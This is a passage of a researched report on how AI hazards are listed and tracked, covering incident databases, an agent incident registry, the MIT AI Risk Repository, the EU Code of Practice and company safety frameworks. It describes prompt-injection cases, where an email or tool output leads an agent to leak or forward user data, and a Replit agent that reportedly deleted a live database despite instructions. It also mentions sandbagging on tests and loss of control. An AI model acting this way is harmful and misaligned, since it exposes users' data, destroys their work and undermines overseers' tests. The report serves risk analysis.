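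Some causes may be impossible to recover. A company may not have logged what its system did, and investigators may be unable to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The problem is worse for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while investigating an agent incident requires activity logs and details of the system. Most entries describe what happened more than why it happened.

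### What companies put in their annual reports

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their important risks to investors in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. These risk sections are a kind of hazard list that companies write before incidents happen. Allmendinger and colleagues used them to check whether companies had listed each kind of harm before an incident and whether they added it afterwards.

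They sorted the incidents and the filings into the same 24 types of risk, mostly with language models, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the incident. In 45% of these incidents, at least one company had already disclosed that type of risk. In half, no company disclosed it before the incident or in the next filing.

Companies disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Even a general warning could count as a match. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed", for example, counted as covering a chatbot's false statements. In a sample of 94 matched incidents, almost half the matches relied on a sentence this general.

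Incidents seldom changed the lists of risks that companies disclosed. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type no company had disclosed, only 99 led to disclosure by the next filing. Companies started disclosing a new type of risk 972 times, but only 6% of these additions came from companies that had suffered an incident of that type in the previous year. Most of the additions (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. The lists seem to have grown mainly because people were talking more about AI, and only rarely because a company had learned from its own failure.

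Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla similarly found a specific disclosure for 1.3% of the incidents they traced.

The companies' engineers may have known more than the filings show. Filings are written for investors, and a single misleading search result is too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The companies may keep much better lists in private, but outsiders can't check them, and McGregor explains why companies might avoid even writing them. A person suing for damages has to establish a harm, and their lawyers would ask for any candid internal account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting. A company that documents an AI failure may be creating evidence against itself, without the kind of protection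 from penalties that pilots get, to some extent, when they report to NASA.

### Incidents without a denominator

Suppose a repository records 40 incidents of some kind one year and 80 the next. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count like this mixes at least three things. Roughly,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded

The count of 80 is consistent with either a rise or a fall in harm per use. If exposure tripled over the year and reporting stayed the same, harm per use fell by a third. If journalists also became twice as likely to report each case, it fell by two-thirds. If neither exposure nor reporting changed, harm per use doubled.

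Their remedy is to ask a narrow question and estimate harm and exposure separately. In one case study, they ask how often a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought its help with them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. It had twelve for 2025, and a language model estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

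Almost all of that jump must come from three composite entries, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, because the other nine were individual cases and safety tests. The upper estimate is also eleven times the lower one. Mengesha and colleagues treat such figures as a minimum for the true amount of harm, and they want analysts to give no answer when the top of the plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom. Waymo's analysts, by contrast, can calculate crashes per mile and debate small adjustments.

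### How new capabilities date the record

The AIID's older entries include gender bias in machine translation and a Tesla identifying the moon as a yellow traffic light. Deepfakes are now a large group. As of March 2025, both the developer and the user of the AI system were unknown in 9.4% of incidents, and Richards and colleagues found that 80% of those involved deepfakes. That is about 72 incidents, or 7.5% of the database, not counting deepfakes whose developer or user was known. According to McGregor, by June 2026 *The Guardian* had used the AIID's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale".

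An engineer would learn little about an agent that can delete files if the AIID added a hundred more deepfake scams. In most such scams, the image or voice generator did what the scammer wanted. The AIID classifies technical causes with the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which was not designed for incidents without a technical failure. Paeth and colleagues suggest not applying it to them.

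Categories based on technology also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues think a taxonomy written before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". This is a plausible illustration rather than a measurement. If the editors add new categories, they must reclassify the old incidents before they can compare new years with old ones. If they keep the old categories, "other" fills up with unrelated failures and the list still appears complete, just as a nuclear list does when it includes "Cause unknown". A Good-Turing estimate based on such categories would also be misleadingly low.

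Reclassifying incidents by hand takes a lot of work. In 2024 the AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which 188 were classified under the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy and 214 under its main taxonomy of harms. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues reported that no taxonomy covered the whole database. The OECD is using language models to relabel its older entries, which is much faster but makes the record also depend on the model used.

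### The Agent Incident Registry

Another response to new capabilities is to start a separate list. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected public reports about AI agents from 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source.

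Their most useful decision was to separate realised harm from demonstrations. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's data, but nobody has documented harm to a customer from that flaw. Many lists would count both as incidents.

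| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involved realised harm, but that figure depends heavily on how many researchers happened to publish. Kumar and colleagues show this with the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. One security researcher's website was the source of 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding that website raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

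The same effect can make autonomy look dangerous. Among those 336 records, realised harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records were vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. Among attacks and safety failures alone, harm occurred at about the same rate, in 6 of 7 cases for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents. These records therefore can't establish that more autonomous agents are more dangerous, though they may well be.

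### Comparing the registry with a test set

Developers often test agents with collections of attacks. InjecAgent, a collection from 2024, pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. In each case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the agent fails if it obeys. For example, the agent might open an email and find an instruction to forward the user's files.

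Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent's cases with their registry, which has twelve categories for the part of a system involved, such as a coding agent, a browser agent or a stored memory. The cases correspond to three of these categories. More importantly, every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but 92 of the registry's safety failures do not, so adding more hidden instructions would not test for failures like the one at Replit.

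The figure of 92 failures overstates the gap. The paper's breakdowns imply that 44 of them involved physical machines running on other kinds of AI, which nobody would expect a software test set to cover. In ten more, the AI did not take the harmful action itself. In the remaining 38, a generative agent did something harmful, or nearly did, without an attacker. Those cases are enough to show that testing only for attacks misses an important kind of hazard. The authors' employer sells security products for agents, so it benefits from finding gaps, but anyone can check this one by reading the test cases.

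This is a good use of an incomplete record, because a single well-documented event is enough to show that a hazard list or test set has left something out. But the record can't show that a list or test set is complete, since a test set that covered all 487 records could still omit the failure that matters most.

Kumar and colleagues refuse to estimate how often agents fail, because they don't know how many agents are running or how many tasks went well, and hardly anyone publishes a report when a safeguard works. One record can also cover either a single victim or a campaign with thousands of downloads. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed.

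The 115 duplicates can't be used to estimate how complete the search was either, because the sources copy from one another and were never a random sample. The repetition shows only which events are well known. If an agent damaged a company's files, and its owner restored them and told nobody, the incident would not be in any of the 17 kinds of source.

### Do past incidents help developers find hazards?

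The AIID's Risk Checklists feature is perhaps the closest thing in AI to a hazard checklist based on accident history. A developer enters what a system is for and how it works, and gets back incidents involving similar systems. The feature relies on the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, so in 2024 it could draw on only about a quarter of the database.

Two research groups have tested similar ideas on people who build or choose AI systems. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that takes a developer's draft instructions to a language model and shows news articles about related incidents. The tool also uses a language model to suggest who might be harmed and how. In a study of 42 people who prototype AI applications, participants were better at identifying harms without help after using it. Because the tool combines real incidents with generated suggestions,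 it is hard to tell how much the incidents contributed.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) drafts risk reports automatically from 450,000 model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models, and 600 incidents. Fifty developers preferred the reports to ordinary model cards. In a second study, with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, the reports led people to choose a model more carefully.

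These results are encouraging evidence that the tool can prompt users to think of hazards, which is what MOD wanted from its checklists, but they don't show how complete the resulting set of hazards is. To test completeness, researchers would have to give the tool only incidents from before some date and check which later failures its users foresaw, much as Paltrinieri tried to do with Toulouse and Buncefield.

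### The case for keeping an imperfect record

The AIID's maintainers accept most of these criticisms. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to remain unknown even if reporting becomes mandatory, but argue that aviation and cybersecurity collect incidents despite uncertainty. They recommend marking which causes are known and which are only possible, so that later editors can correct them. McGregor argues that without a shared record every product team starts from zero, and notes that the OECD based its common reporting framework partly on the AIID's work.

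Some critics also find value in the record. Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid each other's technical mistakes, but they think it is more useful for studying what happens after a failure, such as who responds and which victims get a serious answer. The strongest argument for using the record in a hazard list is that once an entry exists, a developer can no longer reasonably claim that nobody could have foreseen that kind of failure, even if the entry doesn't explain the cause.

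McGregor is less optimistic about the rest of his plan. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but after eight years they mostly haven't. He now suggests that governments start with security incidents, where sharing is already normal. For companies, he proposes that in-house lawyers turn internal incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal liability. The next design team could then learn from those incidents, but an outside assessor reading the requirements might be unable to tell which incidents they came from, or how many other incidents never became requirements.

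## The MIT AI Risk Repository: a hazard list drawn from literature

Incident repositories hold only failures that became public. Researchers have also written dozens of lists of what could go wrong with AI, and the MIT AI Risk Repository combines them. Its latest edition has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) recommends using the repository's categories as a checklist for design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment". That comes close to claiming the list is complete, although the repository classifies risks and its entries need not describe anything that has happened.

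### How the team built the repository

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that combined a term for AI with words such as "taxonomy" and "risk". Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the papers most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after a long run of irrelevant papers, leaving more than half of the 17,288 records unread. The team then read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

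The keyword search found only 21 of the 43 lists, fewer than half. Another 13 came from following citations, and experts suggested the remaining nine. One of four papers that the team already considered essential ranked several thousand places down in the search results until they switched to a different ranking model. These results are a reason for caution about completeness claims that rest on a keyword search.

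The team excluded non-English documents and those about a single sector, place or type of risk. This made the work manageable but left out the narrow lists that most resemble an engineer's checklist.

The repository quotes each risk in its author's own words and sorts the entries in two ways. One is a causal taxonomy, adapted from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies risks by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. When someone uses a chatbot to write fake political news, for example, a human causes intended harm after deployment.

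The domain taxonomy sorts entries by the type of hazard or harm. It began as a 2022 list of language-model risks by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with six broad areas. When entries didn't fit, the team changed the categories and tried again. They ended with seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
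5. Human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on a chatbot
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The seventh domain was missing from the DeepMind list and now holds 26% of the entries, more than any other. Slattery and colleagues could place 87% of the entries in the domain taxonomy. The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. One person sorted each entry, and they have not yet tested whether independent users would sort the entries the same way.

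### What the growth shows

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the size of each edition in round numbers.

| Edition | Documents added | Entries added | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

The entries add up to 1,870, which is 145 more than the 1,725 that Slattery and colleagues report. The figure for the December edition is probably too high, since *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, counts 1,612 entries in April 2025, which would leave only 113 of the 1,725 for December. The repository seems not to have grown since then, because *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) still cites 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks.

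The number of entries has more than doubled. Most of the growth seems to come from more people writing lists, and from some dividing their subject more finely, rather than from the discovery of new hazards. All but five of the 74 documents appeared after 2020. Finer division is probably why nine documents added about 600 entries in April 2025.

Many of the 1,725 entries also restate others. The team did not merge entries that describe the same risk, and it counted an author's category and subcategories separately, so "Privacy risks" and a more specific entry about leaked information count as two. Three of the documents are successive taxonomies by overlapping groups of DeepMind authors, and the first two each cover 13 of the 24 subdomains.

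The clearest new hazard is multi-agent risk, for which the team added a subdomain in April 2025. These risks arise when AI systems that may each be safe alone interact badly. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for giving way to an ambulance blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although all were trying to clear it. Only five of the documents cover such risks.

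The addition of only one subdomain in sixteen months doesn't show that the list is nearly complete, because broad categories can absorb new hazards without anyone noticing. The subdomain for lack of capability or robustness covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", which would fit almost any malfunction of any future system. The Good-Turing estimate can't settle the question because, as with Waymo's crashes, it depends on how finely the analyst sorts the entries. It is zero when they are sorted by subdomain and close to 100% when they are sorted by wording. The documents also aren't independent samples, since their authors read one another's work.

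To measure real growth, someone would have to go through the entries in order of publication and mark each one that gives an engineer something new to check. The MIT team does not report having done this.

Pooling the lists was still worthwhile. The documents cover eight subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 20. infoDOCKET's *New Research Resource From MIT CSAIL* (2024) reports that even the most thorough document missed about 30% of the risks, probably counted by subdomain. A developer who picks one published framework will therefore miss categories that other authors have listed, much as the analysts at Buncefield missed explosions that were already in the databases.

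### Comparing developers, researchers and incidents

The repository mostly contains risks proposed by researchers. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares these with the risks developers write down and the harms news organisations report. Several members of the team had also worked on RiskRAG, the tool that drafts risk reports from model cards.

Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 of these had a section on risks or limitations, and most of those sections still contained the website's blank template. That left 9,668 cards with any substance, about 2% of the total. These cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, but many developers had copied their text from another card. After removing copies and merging similar entries, the researchers had 2,863 distinct risks.

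GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, did most of the reading. Its extraction of risks agreed with human readers 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. It also sorted the developers' risks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into MIT's seven domains, voting three times on each. It agreed with human sorting 84% of the time on a sample of 50 risks, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. On the MIT entries, it matched the MIT team's own labels 83% of the time. The researchers then reviewed the whole catalogue by hand and found fewer than 1% of the risks misplaced. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless the reviewers, who presumably could see the model's answers, accepted any reasonable label.

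To represent the researchers' side, they used 967 repository entries and kept MIT's labels. They say the entries came from 43 frameworks, but MIT's own history lists about 770 entries for the 43-framework edition.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
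| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The two remaining domains, discrimination and system failures, made up 81% of developers' mentions and 51% of incidents. Developers evidently write about what they can measure while building a model, such as biased output or text that is too long for the model.

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation, but they call the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm forward-looking, because such harm takes longer to appear and is less newsworthy.

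The gap between developers and incidents on malicious use is too large for sorting errors to explain. Copied cards don't explain it either, since malicious use also makes up 4% of the catalogue of distinct risks. The gap between researchers and incidents is much less certain, because GPT-4o labelled the incidents and people labelled the researchers' entries. In the trial on MIT's entries, the model put 32 risks under malicious use that the MIT team had put elsewhere, which is about 3% of the entries and more than for any other domain. If it did the same with 3% of the incidents, more than half of the five-point gap could come from the labelling, depending on how many malicious incidents it put elsewhere.

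The share of incidents in each category also depends on when and how they are counted. In the January 2025 data, discrimination and toxicity was the largest category, at 27%. A tracker run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative sorts the same database with a different language-model pipeline, and its largest category is malicious actors, mostly because of fraud and manipulation. Newer deepfake cases may explain the change, or the two pipelines may classify the same incidents differently.

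### Attention and coverage

Even accurate shares would not show that researchers had missed anything. If a list has 100 entries, 20 of them about fraud, and another 100 about environmental harm are added, the share for fraud falls from 20% to 10%, but the list covers fraud as well as it did before.

A hazard's share of the repository's entries measures how much attention researchers give it, but one good entry is enough to cover it. About 164 entries, or 17%, concern malicious use, and the repository has a subdomain for fraud and scams, so someone who works through the subdomains will reach that topic.

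How much attention each hazard gets still matters for other reasons. A team with a week for its safety review will probably spend most of it on the hazards that take up most of the list, and a researcher might sensibly move from a crowded topic to a neglected one. But the incident shares are a poor guide to the right balance, because they reflect the biases of news coverage and don't account for severity. A list that matched the incidents perfectly would include almost nothing about catastrophes that have never happened.

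In the developers' figures, the 2% of model cards with any substantive risk section is a more worrying sign of poor coverage than the 4%. A model card is supposed to list the hazards of one model, so pooling thousands of cards hides what each one lacks. A card for a spam detector can reasonably omit voice cloning, but a card for a voice generator can't. Coverage may be getting worse, since the share of cards with even a nominal risk section fell from 17% to 14% between 2022 and 2024. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model reuse its card. Omissions spread between safety reports in the same way.

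### How to test coverage

A proper test would start with a list fixed at a known date, such as the August 2024 edition of the repository. Researchers would then collect incidents that happened after that date and count how many involved hazards already on the list. They would have to select incidents by when they happened, not when a database added them.

The list and the incidents must also come from separate sources. Two documents in the December 2025 edition are taxonomies built from incidents, one from 499 cases involving generative AI and the other from 135 involving chatbots. Testing that edition on the same cases would be like testing DyPASI on Buncefield after adding Buncefield to its database.

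The hardest part is deciding when an entry matches an incident. For example, a Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database. Under a loose rule, "fail to perform reliably" covers this, and the list passes. Under a stricter rule, an entry counts only if it would have led a competent engineer to a check that exposed the problem beforehand. "Agent can delete live data without a person's approval" would count, because an engineer can test for it on a copy of the database.

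Sidhu and colleagues ask whether incident categories can be exhaustive without being too coarse to be informative. The loose rule has this problem, because any list with a category for "other failures" would score 100%. To guard against it, researchers could write the rule down in advance, have two raters apply it separately, and also give them incidents paired with randomly chosen entries. If the raters accept many of the random pairs, the rule is too loose.

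If 300 later incidents all fit the list under a strict rule, then by the 3/*n* rule of thumb we can be 95% confident that the list misses fewer than about 1% of such incidents. This result would apply only to the kinds of event that reach an incident repository, and only while systems keep failing in similar ways.

Neither Slattery and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues ran a test like this. Allmendinger and colleagues came closest when they compared company filings with later incidents, though their rule for what counted as a match was loose.

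### How specific an entry must be

A checklist entry can be short and still work. MOD's checklist includes the single word "Lasers", which is enough because an engineer can look at a design and see whether it contains one. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", one of the repository's subdomains, describes a harm rather than a part of a system, so the engineer has to work out which feature might cause it. "Governance failure" is even less useful in a design review because it covers problems such as slow legislation, which a chatbot's developer can't fix.

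Developers' own entries range from useless to excellent. Rao and colleagues found "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which apply to every model. They also found warnings about particular dialects, damaged image files and texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the last of which anyone can test in a few minutes.

One entry for a video generator reads "outputs realistic faces". This is true and specific to the model, but it does not identify a hazard. Somebody could use realistic faces to defraud a bank customer, fake a politician's endorsement or make an advertisement, and each use calls for a different safeguard. Rao and colleagues therefore want every entry to state the situation in which harm could occur.

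The following questions illustrate how a broad category might become something that an engineer can check.

| Subdomain | A question with a checkable answer |
|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Can a user copy a stranger's voice from a short recording without proof of consent? |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | If a web page tells the agent to send away a private file, does it obey? |
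| Lack of capability or robustness | Does the model warn the user when it ignores the end of a long document? |

Such questions go out of date faster than the categories and apply to fewer systems, and a list of them can never look complete. An engineer needs both the categories and the questions, just as a nuclear analyst's diagram runs from a release of radioactive material down to a particular valve. The repository has the categories, and some of its 1,725 entries could serve as the questions, but a design team would first have to remove the repetition and turn the entries into checks.

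### Extending the medical-device list

Slattery and colleagues advise users in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, to consider a list made for that field. Medical devices have one in AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The American medical-device standards body AAMI published it with its British counterpart BSI in 2023. The guide keeps the risk-management process that manufacturers already use and extends ISO's mature list of general examples with hazards that the list doesn't spell out. Its topics include poor data management, bias, data security, users who trust the output too much, and systems that keep learning after release. ISO has since taken up its own specification on the subject, ISO/TS 24971-2.

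Building on ISO 14971 helps because the standard requires the manufacturer to connect each hazard to a patient, through a fixed chain of hazard, sequence of events, hazardous situation, and harm. For example, suppose a program that checks photographs of moles for cancer was trained mostly on pale skin, so it misses a melanoma on a patient with dark skin. The doctor trusts the result and sends the patient home, and treatment starts months late. The chain turns the broad headings "bias" and "overtrust" into questions about this device, such as how many melanomas it misses at each skin tone and whether doctors still examine the mole themselves when the program reports nothing.

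The last part of that chain, the harm from a late diagnosis, is well documented because doctors were missing melanomas long before machine learning. The manufacturer only has to work out the new ways machine learning could cause it. The extension is weaker where machine learning introduces a failure with no older equivalent, such as an update that improves average accuracy but makes the program less accurate on images from one hospital's cameras. The guide depends on its writers' foresight for those cases, as the MIT list does.

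The method also relies on the product having an intended use. The manufacturer of the mole program knows who the patients are, who reads the result and what happens next. The developer of a general-purpose model knows none of this in advance, because users decide what the model is for.

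## Lists of catastrophic AI risks that have no precedent

Developers have no mature hazard list to extend for the outcomes people fear most from general-purpose models. No publicly known epidemic began with help from an AI model, and no company has permanently lost control of a model. Regulators and developers have still listed such hazards, much as reactor engineers analysed core melts before any commercial plant had a core melt.

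### The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would affect about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it may shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

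A company that signs up must always include four "specified systemic risks" in its assessment:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
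- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The drafters did not require a past accident for any of these risks. They started from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then considered whether a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would have a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread at scale through products built on the model. They also considered how quickly the risk could develop and whether its effects could be reversed. They drew on a list of 37 possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to evade oversight to a company's weak security, and on "international approaches", which presumably means other groups' existing lists.

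The drafters don't explain how these considerations led to four risks rather than five or ten. For example, they include concentration of power among the risks a company should think about, but don't say why they left it off the compulsory list. This makes it harder for an assessor to challenge a particular exclusion than it was at the Oconee nuclear plant, where the analysts recorded their reasons.

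### How a company must look for other risks

The four specified risks are a minimum. A company also has to search for others, in four steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that the model might pose, based on the five broad types. It has to consider published research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, serious incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel.
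2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, and adds the four specified risks.
4. It writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

The suggested sources include literature reviews, expert interviews, forecasts and incident databases, so a company can use the AI Incident Database. The company must also extrapolate current trends in research and adoption, because the models that matter may not exist yet. When it later evaluates the model, it must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is probably the best chance of finding a hazard that nobody has named.

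*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers) argues that these requirements go beyond current practice, and two other papers support this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. It argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that the list includes every significant risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

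A systematic search can still miss risks, and the Code can let an omission carry over from one model to the next. A company may skip independent evaluation of a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on the relevant tests, and the company must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. If the analysts overlooked a scenario the first time, they may well overlook it again, as happened when chemical plants borrowed each other's safety reports.

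The lead drafters warned of a related problem at the regulator, the AI Office, where nobody was responsible for watching the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit and recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. Nuclear experts overlooked the Davis-Besse incident in similar circumstances.

### What the companies track

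OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each level of capability requires. The table compares their lists, as of the end of 2025, with the Code.

| Hazard | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specified risk | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Threshold | Threshold |
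| Cyberattacks | Specified risk | Tracked | Under investigation, no threshold | Threshold |
| Manipulation | Specified risk | Removed in April 2025 | Not listed | Threshold, added in September 2025 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A source of risk | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| Loss of control | Specified risk | Under research | No separate threshold | Exploratory approach |

All of these lists include weapons, and they disagree most about manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories and leaves persuasion to the company's usage policies and other rules. Such changes are easy to miss. Sixteen months later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*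 (2026) still included harmful persuasion in its summary of the framework.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it revised the framework to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability now counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Mass persuasion could fail at least two of these tests, since it may work slowly and its effects are hard to measure. OpenAI also created research categories for capabilities that might matter later, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do during a test.

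Within five months of that decision, the EU had made it compulsory to include manipulation, and Google DeepMind had added it to its own list. The three organisations had much the same public record of incidents but differed mainly over what a list of severe risks is for.

A company deciding when a safeguard is due can reasonably require that a danger be measurable, because it can't enforce a threshold it can't test. The same requirement is a bad rule for a hazard list, because it excludes real dangers that nobody can yet measure. Engineers had no good way to calculate the blast from a cloud of petrol vapour in the open before one exploded at Buncefield. The Code is more flexible. It requires measurable levels for the four specified risks, but allows other criteria for any further risk that measurable levels don't suit.

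OpenAI's lists are changing again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with the EU Code and California law. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so a risk such as manipulation can now matter for OpenAI's legal compliance without being in its main list. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the main framework too. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new urgency about safeguards to a security incident involving its own models and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

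OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, this means that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage. Listing a hazard correctly is not much use if the safeguards aren't ready when it arrives. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. The company needed an answer less than a year and a half later.

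The lists in the table were not written independently, so their overlap does not show independent agreement. The EU's drafters took existing approaches into account, and companies now adapt their practices to the EU's text. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a template based mainly on the Code, and any developer may copy it. If five companies used this template, they would all have the same list, with the same gaps.

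### What replaces accident history: the case of biological weapons

Biological weapons are a useful example because researchers have tried nearly every substitute for accident data on them.

Developers usually begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen. For a biological attack, somebody has to want to cause mass harm, choose a pathogen, get the materials, produce it and release it without being stopped. The analyst then asks which steps an AI model could make easier. Like the nuclear diagrams that start from a release of radioactive material, a threat model can justify an entry on the list before anything has gone wrong. If every path to the harm has a step that AI could plausibly ease, the hazard belongs on the list. But the analyst still doesn't know how many people would try, or how much difference the AI would make.

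AI-assisted biological attacks have some historical analogues. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that an experienced government scientist had sent them. These cases show that some people want to use such weapons, and they suggest that lack of skill is a barrier. A model that supplied the skill could therefore greatly increase the risk. That step has no precedent, and no case from before 2022 can settle whether a model can do it. Paltrinieri faced a similar gap when he used fire-extinguisher accidents to study carbon capture plants, though carbon dioxide at least behaves the same way in both.

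Capability evaluations test the model directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. High scores are a good reason to keep the hazard on the list because they show that the information is in the model, but not that a beginner could ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer, or keep cells alive by hand.

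Low scores are reassuring only if the test was hard enough and the model performed as well as it could. The Code has companies guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more broadly that in safety cases for frontier models, developers too often treat a model as safe because they found no problem at the time of release. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, base their case for safety on design decisions made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of it.

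### The laboratory trial

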